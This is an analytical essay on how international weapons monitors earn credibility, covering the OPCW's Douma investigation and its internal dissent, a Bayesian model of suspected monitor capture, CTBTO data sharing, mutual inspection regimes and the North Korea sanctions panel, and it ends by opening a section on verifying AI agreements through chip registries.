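The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leak. His deputy led it with two external investigators, according to *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono, 2020). They interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how Henderson recruited university professors to help him, against the mission leader's instructions. He falsely told them that the OPCW was officially engaging them, and he gave them a USB drive of highly protected files. The investigators found that Whelan had kept discussing confidential material with staff after he left in August 2018. They did not find enough evidence that either man had given the assessment to the website.

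When he presented the report, Arias called the inspectors' conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The inquiry could not support that statement. It had looked only at whether staff had broken confidentiality and had not assessed the leaked material, the secretariat said in its reply to questions from the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW (2020). Arias may have been right, but the OPCW took almost three more years to publish a detailed answer to Henderson's argument.

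### The cylinders

The OPCW (2023) published that answer in the attribution team's report on Douma. Syria had refused the team access to the buildings, and in July 2021 it told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed both cylinders. The team therefore worked from the mission's samples, measurements and photographs, and commissioned new tests and simulations.

Henderson's case about the roof terrace depends on how far the cylinder fell. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls h metres lands at a speed of

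v = √(2 × 9.8 × h) metres per second

Henderson assumed a fall of at least 500 metres, which gives an impact speed of almost 100 metres per second. At that speed the cylinder should have passed through the concrete. It had stopped at the surface, so he inferred that someone had laid it over an existing hole. The team's experts calculated that an impact at 55 metres per second, corresponding to a fall of about 175 metres, would produce the damage. Henderson had therefore ruled out only a long fall, and he gave no reason for his minimum of 500 metres.

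A helicopter 175 metres above a rebel-held town is within range of rifle fire, which may lend some support to Henderson's assumption, although the attack came after sunset. The cylinder may also have hit a wall above the terrace first and lost speed, in which case it could have fallen from higher up.

Henderson also thought that the second cylinder could not have fitted through the hole in the bedroom ceiling with its valve intact. The hole was 166 cm long, and the cylinder and its metal frame were together an estimated 167.5 cm long. The team replied that the impact had bent the fins and torn the frame, which shortened the cylinder and frame to about 150 cm.

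The team's account of how this cylinder reached the bed is less convincing. Its experts proposed that it came through the roof almost flat, lost most of its speed, bounced off the floor and turned around in the air. They showed that this could have happened, but not that it did. Still, rebels would have had trouble making the hole by other means. The only taller building close enough was about 16 metres higher. A cylinder pushed off it would have landed at less than 18 metres per second, and the experts calculated that it needed at least 50 to break through. To place the cylinders by hand, people would have had to carry almost 300 kg up narrow stairs in two buildings under shelling, and find or make suitable holes.

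### The chemistry

Chlorine gas reacts and disappears within hours, so chemists look for the compounds it leaves behind. The mission had collected its samples at least two weeks after the attack. The attribution team reviewed results from 68 of them and had two more analysed. It also considered whether someone could have faked the traces.

| Trace | Where it turned up | Other possible source | Why the team rejected it |
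| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrachlorophenol | Concrete in the first building; a pillow cover and paint in the second | Wood preservative | The preservative consists mainly of pentachlorophenol, which was absent |
| Bornyl chloride together with trichlorophenol | Softwood in both buildings | Hydrochloric acid and bleach | Someone would have had to apply them separately and rinse the wood in between, and few scientists knew of this trace in 2018 |
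| Green corrosion | A copper wire hanging from a ceiling in the first building | Weather or salt | The corrosion had the wrong structure and composition |

One laboratory exposed the wood samples to chlorine again to see how much more they could absorb. The amount of trichlorophenol rose only about fivefold in wood that had already been exposed to a lot of gas, but up to a hundredfold in wood that had been exposed to little. Wood from floor level had absorbed more chlorine than wood from two metres up, as expected of a gas heavier than air. Someone sprinkling bleach would have had trouble producing this pattern.

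The tetrachlorophenol result from the first building is a weak point in the table, because it came from a piece of concrete that an unnamed third party collected on 8 April, while rebels still held the town. Anyone who suspects the rebels can reasonably set that sample aside. But OPCW inspectors themselves collected the pillow cover, the paint and the softwood from both buildings, and those samples lead to the same conclusion.

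### The witnesses and the helicopters

The team assessed statements from 66 witnesses, 14 of whom put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Flight records, which included observers' reports, showed no helicopters over Douma between 17:40 and 19:04. Five Mi-8/17 helicopters then left Dumayr airbase, 32 km away, a distance they can cover in about eight minutes. Observers saw five helicopters circling Douma during the period the witnesses described. Oñate (2023), who led the team, added in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council* that it had credible information about a facility at Dumayr for making or loading barrel bombs.

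The finding that the helicopter was Syrian is the hardest to check from outside. Both Syria and Russia flew Mi-8/17s, and Russian forces shared the base. The team relied on unnamed sources to conclude that a Syrian squadron at Dumayr served the Tiger Forces, the elite unit leading the offensive. It also pointed to earlier attacks in which Syrian helicopters had dropped similar cylinders. It had no conclusive information that anyone else had flown the helicopters that evening, but that does not prove Syrians did. Still, nothing in the evidence suggests a Russian crew, and the Syrian air force remains by far the most likely culprit.

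### The critics' objections and the OPCW's replies

The most important scientific objection is that chlorine may not have killed the victims. In June 2018 Whelan and two colleagues consulted toxicologists in Germany who, Whelan (2026) writes, ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. The mission's final report left this opinion out. The doubt was reasonable because chlorine has a strong smell and usually gives people time to flee, but many victims had collapsed close together inside the building. Medical workers had also seen pinpoint pupils and convulsions, and one early report suggested an organophosphate, the chemical family that includes nerve agents. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) argued that an unusually heavy dose of chlorine might explain the severity of the symptoms.

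The attribution team later estimated that the chlorine concentration reached at least 1,000 parts per million; above 400, chlorine kills within minutes. Two computer models of the building showed lethal gas on every floor within three minutes and the stairs impassable even sooner. Many people were in the basement, sheltering from bombs. The usual advice in a gas attack was to move to higher floors, so some of them probably walked up towards the cylinder. A toxicologist new to the case read anonymised accounts from 55 people and found them consistent with a rapid release of chlorine.

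This is a good explanation of why people did not escape. But the team's discussion of symptoms does not mention the German opinion, and it lists constricted pupils without explaining how chlorine would cause them. The laboratories found no nerve agent, including in blood, which makes chlorine a much better explanation than a nerve agent. The OPCW should still have published the German opinion and responded to it.

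Whelan also objects that the mission left out evidence about chlorinated phenols. He says their levels in the samples were no higher than in the natural environment. The attribution team answered with a comparison sample of concrete taken 20 metres from the first building's entrance, in which the laboratory found no reportable amount of these compounds.

Another complaint is that managers altered the drafts. They cut Whelan's text of more than 100 pages to a 34-page interim report and held the rest for more analysis. Whelan protested, but according to the inquiry he then confirmed in writing that he agreed with the published version. According to a United Nations (2020) summary of a statement by a dissenting inspector, apparently Henderson, the team had "serious misgivings" by July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had happened. Those misgivings are evidence that the case was unsettled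 that summer, but the mission did most of its analysis later, when neither man had access to it.

Henderson told Security Council members that, apart from one paramedic, nobody who had gone to Douma helped to write the final report. When Syria asked about this, the secretariat replied only that Henderson had never been a member of the mission. Syria pointed out that the OPCW had listed him in a notification of the team's visits, and that he had measured and tagged the cylinders. The OPCW explained that staff at the command post customarily help out. Both accounts can be true, since Henderson could do the mission's fieldwork without belonging to it. Engineers can calculate an impact from photographs and measurements, but the drafters would have been wise to include someone who had examined the impact site in person.

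Syria also asked about an American briefing to the mission on 5 July 2018. Henderson said that three US officials presented proof of the attack there. The secretariat replied that the Executive Council had asked all members to share relevant information. That request made the meeting proper, but it was unwise to call the whole team to hear from a government that had bombed Syria over the same incident. The interim report, published the next day, did not adopt the American conclusion.

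Other critics complained in the *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* that the mission had merged witnesses' testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies. The attribution team acknowledged minor differences between witnesses but judged their accounts consistent overall. Outsiders cannot check this judgement, because the OPCW keeps the statements secret to protect the witnesses.

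### Faults in the treatment of dissent

Arias gave a poor reason for leaving Henderson's assessment out of the 2019 report. According to SABC News, he said it "pointed at possible attribution" and so lay outside the mission's remit. But the mission had hired three outside experts to study how the cylinders caused the damage. If their work was within its remit, so was Henderson's. The mission could have printed his argument beside theirs and explained why it preferred theirs.

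The OPCW treated Whelan worse. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 about the toxicology and received no reply until June, when Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement. After he tried to reach Arias through two former colleagues, the chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan adds that the chief of cabinet had been France's representative to the OPCW when France bombed Syria. Someone else should have handled the complaint, though the chief of cabinet's former post doesn't prove bias.

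Whelan challenged his punishment before the same tribunal that had ruled for José Bustani. The judges found that the OPCW had denied him due process, ordered it to reverse the sanction and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had asked for. They did not consider what happened in Douma, though Whelan calls the case a vindication of the inspectors' main allegations.

These faults gave people good reason to distrust the OPCW in 2019, when it asked them to accept its conclusions without showing them the disagreement behind those conclusions. But the faults do not explain why softwood in two buildings contained the same traces of chlorine gas.

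### Evidence since Assad fell

In December 2024, the month Bashar al-Assad's government fell, medical workers who had treated patients in Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's officials had pressed them to give false testimony to the OPCW. The attribution team had reported such threats in 2023. The new accounts weaken Russia's claim that the attack was staged, which Russia had supported with witnesses from Douma's hospital. However, the accounts are recollections by people who now live under Assad's enemies.

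Syria's new government accepts that Assad's forces used chemical weapons. Its foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, promised the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2025 that the government would destroy any that remained. The government has an interest in blaming its predecessor, so its agreement adds little to the case. Its records and the access it gives inspectors are more useful. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 suspected sites, according to Al-Bab, and at least four may be sites Syria should have declared. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has since heard of more than 100 others. The authorities have handed over 37 boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents and are looking for 75 cylinders that disappeared near Aleppo.

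Nobody has published a document about Douma from these boxes. A flight log from Dumayr for the evening of 7 April 2018 would directly test the attribution.

### How the laboratories check each other

So that governments do not have to trust any one laboratory, OPCW staff split each sample, and at least two designated laboratories analyse the parts separately. The inspected state may keep a portion for its own tests. To stay designated, a laboratory must keep passing proficiency tests, in which it identifies chemicals that the organisers have hidden in samples. The OPCW's own laboratory also mixes in control samples, whose contents it knows, under coded labels. These checks are likely to catch a laboratory that invents results or misses chemicals. Designers could test an AI judge of evidence in much the same way.

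In April 2018 the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in Salisbury. On 14 April Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, quoted a confidential laboratory report that mentioned BZ, an incapacitating drug that NATO countries had once held. He suggested that BZ was the real poison. The OPCW answered that the BZ came from a control sample and had nothing to do with Salisbury. Lavrov had quoted a genuine result, but listeners could not tell what it meant without knowing which sample it came from.

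These safeguards protect a sample only after inspectors have collected it. If someone had soaked a piece of wood in chlorine the day before inspectors collected it, every honest laboratory would report the same traces. Laboratory tests also cannot show who flew a helicopter or whether inspectors sampled the right rooms. Henderson's dispute with the OPCW was about a hole in a roof, so more chemical tests would not have settled it.

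### The break-in attempt in The Hague and Russia's position

On 13 April 2018, the day before Lavrov's statement, Dutch intelligence officers caught four members of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters. They had parked a hired car at the hotel next door, with an antenna and other equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The Dutch expelled them the same day and made the case public in October. Some of the team had planned to go on to Switzerland, and they had been researching a laboratory in Spiez that worked for the OPCW. Russia said the visit was routine.

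The OPCW was then dealing with the Salisbury case and preparing to send inspectors to Douma, so a successful break-in could have exposed witnesses, laboratory results and travel plans. Britain also accused the GRU of emailing OPCW staff in May 2018 while posing as the Swiss authorities. Arias said the attempt at the hotel was not the first against the organisation.

Some of Russia's information may have come from inside the OPCW. Al-Bab notes that in April 2019, weeks before Henderson's assessment appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter making very similar points about the cylinders. The resemblance is only a reason for suspicion, because Russian forces controlled the sites and Russian officials could have reached the same views on their own.

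In May 2014, attackers in Syria hit an OPCW convoy with a bomb and gunfire as it travelled to investigate a reported chlorine attack, and the inspectors had to turn back.

Russia is still a member of the OPCW and votes in the Conference, but it has lost influence there. It lost elections to the Executive Council in 2023 and November 2024, and the second defeat kept it off the Council throughout 2025 and into 2026. It still rejects the attribution team's authority. When the secretariat asked it for information about Douma in January 2022, it replied that the 2018 decision was unlawful and that it therefore had no duty to help.

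The OPCW's mandate to name culprits is still limited in Ukraine. In reports in November 2024 and in 2025, it confirmed that samples from Ukrainian front-line positions contained CS, a tear gas that the Convention forbids in war. Ukraine blames Russia, which denies using it. The visiting experts had no mandate to determine who was responsible, because the 2018 decision ordered the secretariat to identify culprits only in Syria. Elsewhere, the state where the attack happened has to ask for help identifying them.

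## How a finding can convince the state it accuses

Leaders who have ordered a secret weapons programme already know it exists, but a finding against them can still persuade officials who weren't told about it, their voters, and allied governments deciding whether to keep defending them. These groups are also among the most likely to suspect that the monitoring body works for the other side, and even a fairly small suspicion removes most of an accusation's force.

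### The arithmetic of distrust

Suppose an honest monitor reports a violation in 90% of the cases where a state has cheated and in 5% of the cases where it has not. Its accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.05, or 18. An observer who thought guilt 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9) should now think it 67% likely (odds of 2 to 1).

Now suppose the observer sees a chance c that a rival has captured the monitor, and that a captured monitor always accuses. The accusation then multiplies the odds by

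((1 − c) × 0.9 + c) / ((1 − c) × 0.05 + c)

The top line is the chance of an accusation if the state is guilty, and the bottom line is the chance if it is innocent. Capture barely changes a guilty state's chance of being accused, because an honest monitor would probably have accused it anyway. But it greatly increases an innocent state's chance, from 5% to 24% at c = 0.2.

| Chance of capture (c) before the report | Factor for guilt | Belief in guilt after an accusation, from 10% | Belief in capture after the accusation |
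| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 9.3 | 51% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 30% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 88% |

The factor falls fastest when suspicion is low, and a 5% suspicion of capture is enough to halve it. Better instruments can't make up for this, because the factor can never exceed 1/c. At c = 0.2, it would rise only from 3.8 to 5 even if the honest monitor never made a mistake. A monitoring body in that position would gain more from making itself harder to capture than from buying a better laboratory.

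The last column shows why disputes about monitors get worse after a report. Suppose an ally and an old enemy of the accused state both put the chance of capture at 20%, but the ally thinks guilt 1% likely and the enemy thinks it 50% likely. After the accusation, the ally should put the chance of guilt at about 4% and of capture at 81%, while the enemy should put them at 79% and 34%. They now disagree about the monitor, even though they agreed about it beforehand, read the same report and reasoned correctly.

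The possibility of capture doesn't weaken a clearance from the same monitor. A captured monitor never clears the state, so a clearance must come from an honest one. It multiplies the odds of innocence by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, whatever the value of c, and the observer's 10% suspicion falls to about 1%.

A guilty government therefore benefits from discrediting the monitor. It expects an honest monitor to accuse it nine times out of ten. If it has already persuaded observers that there is a 20% chance the monitor is captured, an accusation will lead them to put the probability of guilt at 30% instead of 67%. If inspectors miss the violation and clear the government, the campaign will not have hurt its credibility. An innocent government has less to gain, because an honest monitor will accuse it only one time in 20. But an innocent government that sincerely believes the monitor is captured also expects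 an accusation and will complain just as loudly, so complaints about bias are poor evidence of guilt.

The calculation assumes that a captured monitor always accuses. A cleverer captor would let the monitor clear the captor's enemy on small matters, so that others would believe it on the large one. The IAEA's statements that it had no credible sign of a current Iranian weapons programme are therefore good evidence against the crude kind of capture, but weaker evidence against the subtle kind. Observers may also fear that the accused state's friends control the monitor. If they see a 20% chance that it would clear the state regardless of the evidence, a clearance multiplies the odds of innocence by only 3.4. A government that convinces the world that inspectors are corrupt may therefore weaken a later finding in its own favour. Iraq took that risk by calling inspectors spies for years, and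 in early 2003 it needed other governments to believe them.

The calculation also assumes that observers see only the verdict. Real reports contain evidence that readers can weigh without trusting whoever wrote the report, such as the wood samples in the OPCW's report on Douma. A distrusted monitoring body can therefore regain some of its persuasiveness by publishing more evidence. But it can't publish everything, because some evidence would identify witnesses or reveal how a government collects intelligence.

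### Accusations from a friend

Distrust weakens an accusation because observers fear that the monitor was likely to accuse the state anyway. By the same reasoning, an accusation is stronger when it comes from a monitor that was likely to defend the state. The political scientist Randall Calvert developed this idea in a 1985 model of how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice. He found that under some conditions it is rational to listen selectively to advisers who share one's own leanings, even when their advice is no easier to get than anyone else's. Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation warns a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

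Suppose a monitor friendly to the accused state reports violations in 40% of real cases and 0.5% of innocent ones. Its accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 80, which raises a 10% probability of guilt to 90%. The neutral monitor's accusation raises it only to 67%. A cautious government that won't support sanctions unless it is 80% sure could therefore act on the friendly monitor's accusation alone, but not on the neutral monitor's. The friendly monitor still misses most violations, so it shouldn't be the only monitor, and it would be useless if it never accused the state at all.

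Kydd (2002) makes a related argument about mediators in *Which Side Are You On?*. In his model, one country holds something that another wants, such as an island, and has to decide how much to concede without knowing whether the other would fight. A mediator has some evidence about this and can pass it on or lie. If the mediator reports that the other country is weak, the first country concedes less and the risk of war rises. A neutral mediator who cares only about preventing war will therefore always report that the other country is ready to fight. The first country knows this and ignores the message.

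A mediator can be strongly tempted to lie. In Kydd's numerical example, the mediator's clue about the other country is right 60% of the time. Suppose the clue suggests that the other country is weak, and the first country believes whatever the mediator says. The risk of war is then about 20% if the mediator tells the truth and about 3% if the mediator lies. A mediator who partly shares the first country's interests still has a reason to tell the truth, because they also want the country to keep whatever it safely can. One who shares those interests too strongly would urge the country to hold out regardless of the clue, and so is no more believable than a neutral mediator.

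Kydd's two main cases are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to convince Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the islands they had seized. Haig sympathised with the British, and when Haig's envoy delivered the warning, General Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin helped persuade the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to give way over Kosovo. Russia was Serbia's friend, so Milosevic could believe a Russian warning that NATO might invade. The comparison is suggestive, but by then NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months, which must have helped Milosevic take the warning seriously.

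Inspectors usually report on equipment and materials, not on whether a rival will fight, so Kydd's result doesn't apply to neutral inspectors in general. It does apply to a director-general whose main aim is to prevent a war, because such a person has a reason to play down evidence that could justify an attack, and governments that favour an attack will discount any reassurance. Kydd allows that listeners can believe a sender who has no stake in what they do next, such as a stranger they ask for the time, but few heads of monitoring bodies are that indifferent.

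Kydd also explains why a country might accept a mediator who is biased against it. If everyone expects countries to accept mediation, a refusal looks like an attempt to hide weakness. Inspections can work the same way when people take a refusal as a sign of guilt. A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt when the state has another good reason to refuse, as Iran has had since its enemies bombed the sites inspectors want to see.

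### Why a mixed committee is more convincing

Most findings pass through a committee of governments, and its membership affects how much outsiders can learn from its approval. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* asks why powerful states seek the Security Council's approval before using force when they could act without it. His answer draws on research on the US Congress, which found that a committee's support for a bill is informative to other legislators when its members disagree with each other and its middle member is close to the middle of the whole legislature. A committee of enthusiasts would have backed the bill anyway. The Security Council resembles the more divided committee, so outsiders can learn from its approval. They learn very little from the approval of a coalition that one government has assembled for the occasion, because it resembles a committee of enthusiasts.

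Thompson studies permission to use force, but one piece of his evidence is about inspections. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN if it disagreed with the Bush administration about Iraq's weapons. His theory predicts this result, but it comes from a single poll in a country friendly to both. *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman 2009) discusses a further implication, that governments may change a policy to win an international organization's approval and the public support that comes with it.

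The mathematics behind these ideas is less secure than the ideas themselves. *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy* (Chapman 2007) models a leader who may consult an international institution before asking the public to support a policy. Chapman concluded that leaders gain from consulting institutions that are reluctant to change the status quo, because those institutions' support is more convincing. But *Information and International Institutions Revisited* (Fey, Jo and Kenkel 2012) showed that his solution was wrong. The public in his solution overlooks the fact that if leaders take only some kinds of proposal to the institution, the choice whether to consult it already reveals something about the proposal.

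When Fey and his co-authors corrected the error, they found solutions in which the institution's leanings made no difference to the public. Chapman's model has many other solutions, so his intuition may still be right, but the model doesn't establish it. The calculation for an unexpected accusation is sounder because it needs only Bayes' rule and the observer's estimates of how often each adviser accuses.

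A leader is sometimes better off with fewer advisers. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a friendly but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. In some cases the leader does best to drop the friendly adviser, because the other is then more willing to tell the truth. Putting an inspector from every bloc on each team may therefore make the team's reports more believable without making every inspector more honest.

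### Sending everyone the data

A monitoring body can also need less trust if it distributes its measurements and lets governments draw their own conclusions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, does this. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), its network has 337 facilities, which monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, or test the air for radioactive particles. Under the treaty (CTBTO, 2023), the secretariat receives, analyses and reports on the data, but the member states judge whether a tremor was a nuclear test. A member that suspects another can take its concern to an Executive Council of 51 states.

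A rival would gain less by capturing this secretariat than by capturing one that issues verdicts. If the secretariat falsified an analysis, the result would conflict with recordings that every member can obtain, and often with readings from members' own seismographs. Daley points out that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that the treaty's negotiators later adopted. Governments could therefore argue about the instruments before any of them had an accusation to defend.

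A 2026 dispute shows how far shared data can settle an argument. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day that its network had detected nothing on that date in 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement to rebut the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

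*Mysterious 2020 explosion in China had hallmarks of nuclear test* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that another American official, Christopher Yeaw, then gave details on 17 February. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's test site, and that there was very little possibility it was anything but an explosion. The station belongs to the CTBTO's network, according to ThePrint. Both governments were thus relying on the CTBTO, the United States on its recording and China on its director's statement.

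In a second statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Floyd added that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, notes that the coordinates he gave are well over 100 km from the Lop Nur test site. They are also about 60 km apart. These distances count against Yeaw's account, but not decisively, because such faint tremors are hard to locate precisely.

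China had wrongly treated Floyd's first statement as an acquittal. In that statement, the CTBTO (2026) put the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. If the network would almost always miss a much smaller test, then "nothing detected" is about as likely whether or not China carried one out, so it should hardly change anyone's mind, even if they trust the CTBTO to be independent.

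Because the data were shared, neither side could invent a large explosion or deny that the ground had moved. But most governments have few seismologists and must choose whose analysis to believe, so the distrust that the system was meant to avoid returns when the data are interpreted. The supply of data also depends on the countries that host the stations. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes a State Department complaint, from a June 2020 report, that China had frequently blocked the flow of data from stations on its territory.

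Inspectors could look for a crater or radioactive gas, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Better detection may narrow this gap in verification. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). But if the United States doesn't share the resulting methods, it will be able to make more accusations that other countries can't check.

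### Rivals who inspect each other

Two rivals can do without a neutral judge if each sends its own inspectors to the other. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked that no banned missiles left through the gate. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the calculation above, each government could set c close to zero because it had chosen and paid its own inspectors.

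This only works for the two governments concerned. An American inspector's report that Russia has cheated may convince Washington, but the Indian government would see it as an accusation by Russia's main rival. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the right to inspect expired in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia denied it and made counter-accusations about American launchers in Europe, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The two sides could talk in a commission created by the treaty, but no one had the authority to examine the missile and decide whether it broke the treaty.

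Mutual inspection also has the sharpest transparency–security trade-off, because it gives a country's secrets directly to the rival most likely to use them. It becomes unmanageable as membership grows, since two states form one pair, ten form 45, and 180 form 16,110. Small states could not afford to inspect everyone and would rely on the reports of larger ones.

Argentina and Brazil both had secret uranium enrichment programmes under military rule. After civilians returned to power, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 the two governments compromised by creating a joint agency in Rio de Janeiro, known as ABACC, to account for all their nuclear material. Each government appoints two of its four commissioners. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants, but they do so on the agency's behalf and under common rules. An Argentine minister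 who doubts Brazil's figures can therefore ask for a report that Argentines helped to write.

The agency's weakness is that each government might be hiding a small programme from the rest of the world. Neither would then have much reason to expose the other, and their joint clearance would be worth little to anyone else. The IAEA therefore also inspects both countries, under an agreement among the two governments and the two agencies that took effect in 1994. Because the arrangement came after the rivalry had cooled, it is good evidence that mutual inspection can preserve trust between neighbours, but not that it can create trust between states preparing for war.

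### Who inspects under past agreements

In April 2026, two teams used a database of arms control agreements, compiled by researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, to count who does the inspecting. The data cover 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts 31 agreements behind these mechanisms, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33. Neither team explains the difference, but their percentages agree.

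| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| An institution, new or existing | 5% | 47% |

Of the mechanisms, 26% are multilateral institutions that the agreement itself created, and 21% are existing ones that it borrowed. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors give two reasons why larger agreements turn to institutions: hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The data support the first reason better than the second. Institutions become more common when more states are involved, but the data don't measure whether anyone believed the findings.

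Institutions also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, although they account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are hostile. A simpler explanation is that two superpowers that already inspect each other routinely have less need of a special procedure for investigating suspicions, while most members of a large treaty have no inspectors of their own to send.

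Moreover, these examples come from the text of agreements, not from actual inspections. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member demanded a challenge inspection, even though the voting rules make one very hard to stop. A government may decide that an accusation isn't worth a quarrel with Moscow or Washington, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such inspection rights go unused when the violator has a powerful patron. They would prefer inspections that begin automatically when instruments record something abnormal, so that no government has to make the first accusation. Someone would still have to decide what counts as abnormal, and states would fight over that decision.

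### The North Korea panel and its replacement

The UN's panel on North Korea had an unusual source of credibility, because it included experts from countries friendly to North Korea. The Security Council created it in 2009 to report on violations of the sanctions against the country's weapons programmes. It eventually had eight experts, including one from each of the Council's five permanent members. When its reports described smuggled oil or banned arms sales, a Chinese and a Russian expert had usually signed them. An accusation is more convincing when it comes from someone expected to side with the accused, so those two signatures should have counted for more than the other six.

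The panel worked by consensus, which gave each expert a chance to weaken the text. In 2018 the American ambassador to the UN accused Russia of pressing the panel to alter a report that implicated Russians. The published findings were probably milder than the evidence justified, but a mild finding signed by a Russian may persuade more people in Russia's part of the world than a harsh one by Americans.

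By early 2024 the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea was looking into reports that the country was sending Russia weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted in favour, and China abstained. Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and wanted the Council to set an end date for them. The timing makes it likely that Russia wanted to stop the panel from investigating its own purchases. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained in force, but the UN no longer had a team of experts to report on who was breaking them.

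In October 2024 eleven governments (the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Russia can't veto the team, which doesn't have to soften its language for a Russian expert. Its first report, in May 2025, described North Korean shipments of missiles and millions of rounds of ammunition to Russia. North Korea rejected the team as illegitimate.

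The team is close to what Thompson means by a coalition of the like-minded, since all its members already opposed North Korea's weapons programmes and supported Ukraine. A diplomat from an uncommitted country might see an even chance that the team would make the charge whatever the evidence. If that diplomat initially thought the charge 10% likely to be true, the team's accusation should raise the figure only to 17%. However, few diplomats would start as low as 10% for North Korea, which has been caught evading sanctions many times. One who started at 70% would reach 81%. The coalition's accusation may be enough to confirm a suspicion about a notorious offender, but it would add little to suspicion of a state with a clean record.

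In April 2025, before the team had published anything, Russia and North Korea both acknowledged that North Korean troops had fought for Russia in its Kursk region. This confirmed one of the team's main charges better than its own report could. Western and South Korean officials had been saying the same since the previous autumn, but doubters could dismiss them as enemies of both countries. They had no such grounds for doubt once Russia's own chief of staff had praised the soldiers.

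The coalition can't count on confessions, but it can give outsiders evidence to check. If it publishes a ship's name, the date it left port and a satellite photograph of its cargo, a sceptic in Jakarta or Brasília can compare the claim with commercial shipping records. Serial numbers and photographs of missile debris can also help, if investigators from an uncommitted country are allowed to examine the pieces. The coalition could also invite such a country to join, with the right to publish a dissent. That would slow its work and might lead to embarrassing disagreements, but Russia would find a report signed by India or Brazil much harder to dismiss than one from eleven countries friendly to Washington.

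## Who builds the equipment that verifies AI agreements

A satellite can photograph a ship loading missiles, but a photograph of a data centre shows little more than its size. The chips inside could be forecasting the weather or training a model that a treaty forbids. Telling which requires measuring equipment inside the building, and whoever makes that equipment could rig it. The data centre's owner fears that it will secretly pass on what it measures, while the inspector fears that it will report a forbidden training run as an ordinary one.

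### What inspectors would measure

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues built their proposals around specialised AI chips, which are physical objects and much easier to control than the other ingredients of a model, data and algorithms. They concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years with a serious effort.

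Counting chips is the simplest measurement. A registry would list each chip and its owner, so inspectors need a way to tell chips apart. A manufacturer can put a secret cryptographic key in each chip, though experts disagree about how well these keys resist attack. If inspectors visit rarely, they could instead glue glitter to each chip and photograph the pattern, which is hard to copy. There are millions of chips, too many to check physically very often, but Harack and colleagues think inspectors could examine all the hardware in a data centre once and samples of it later.

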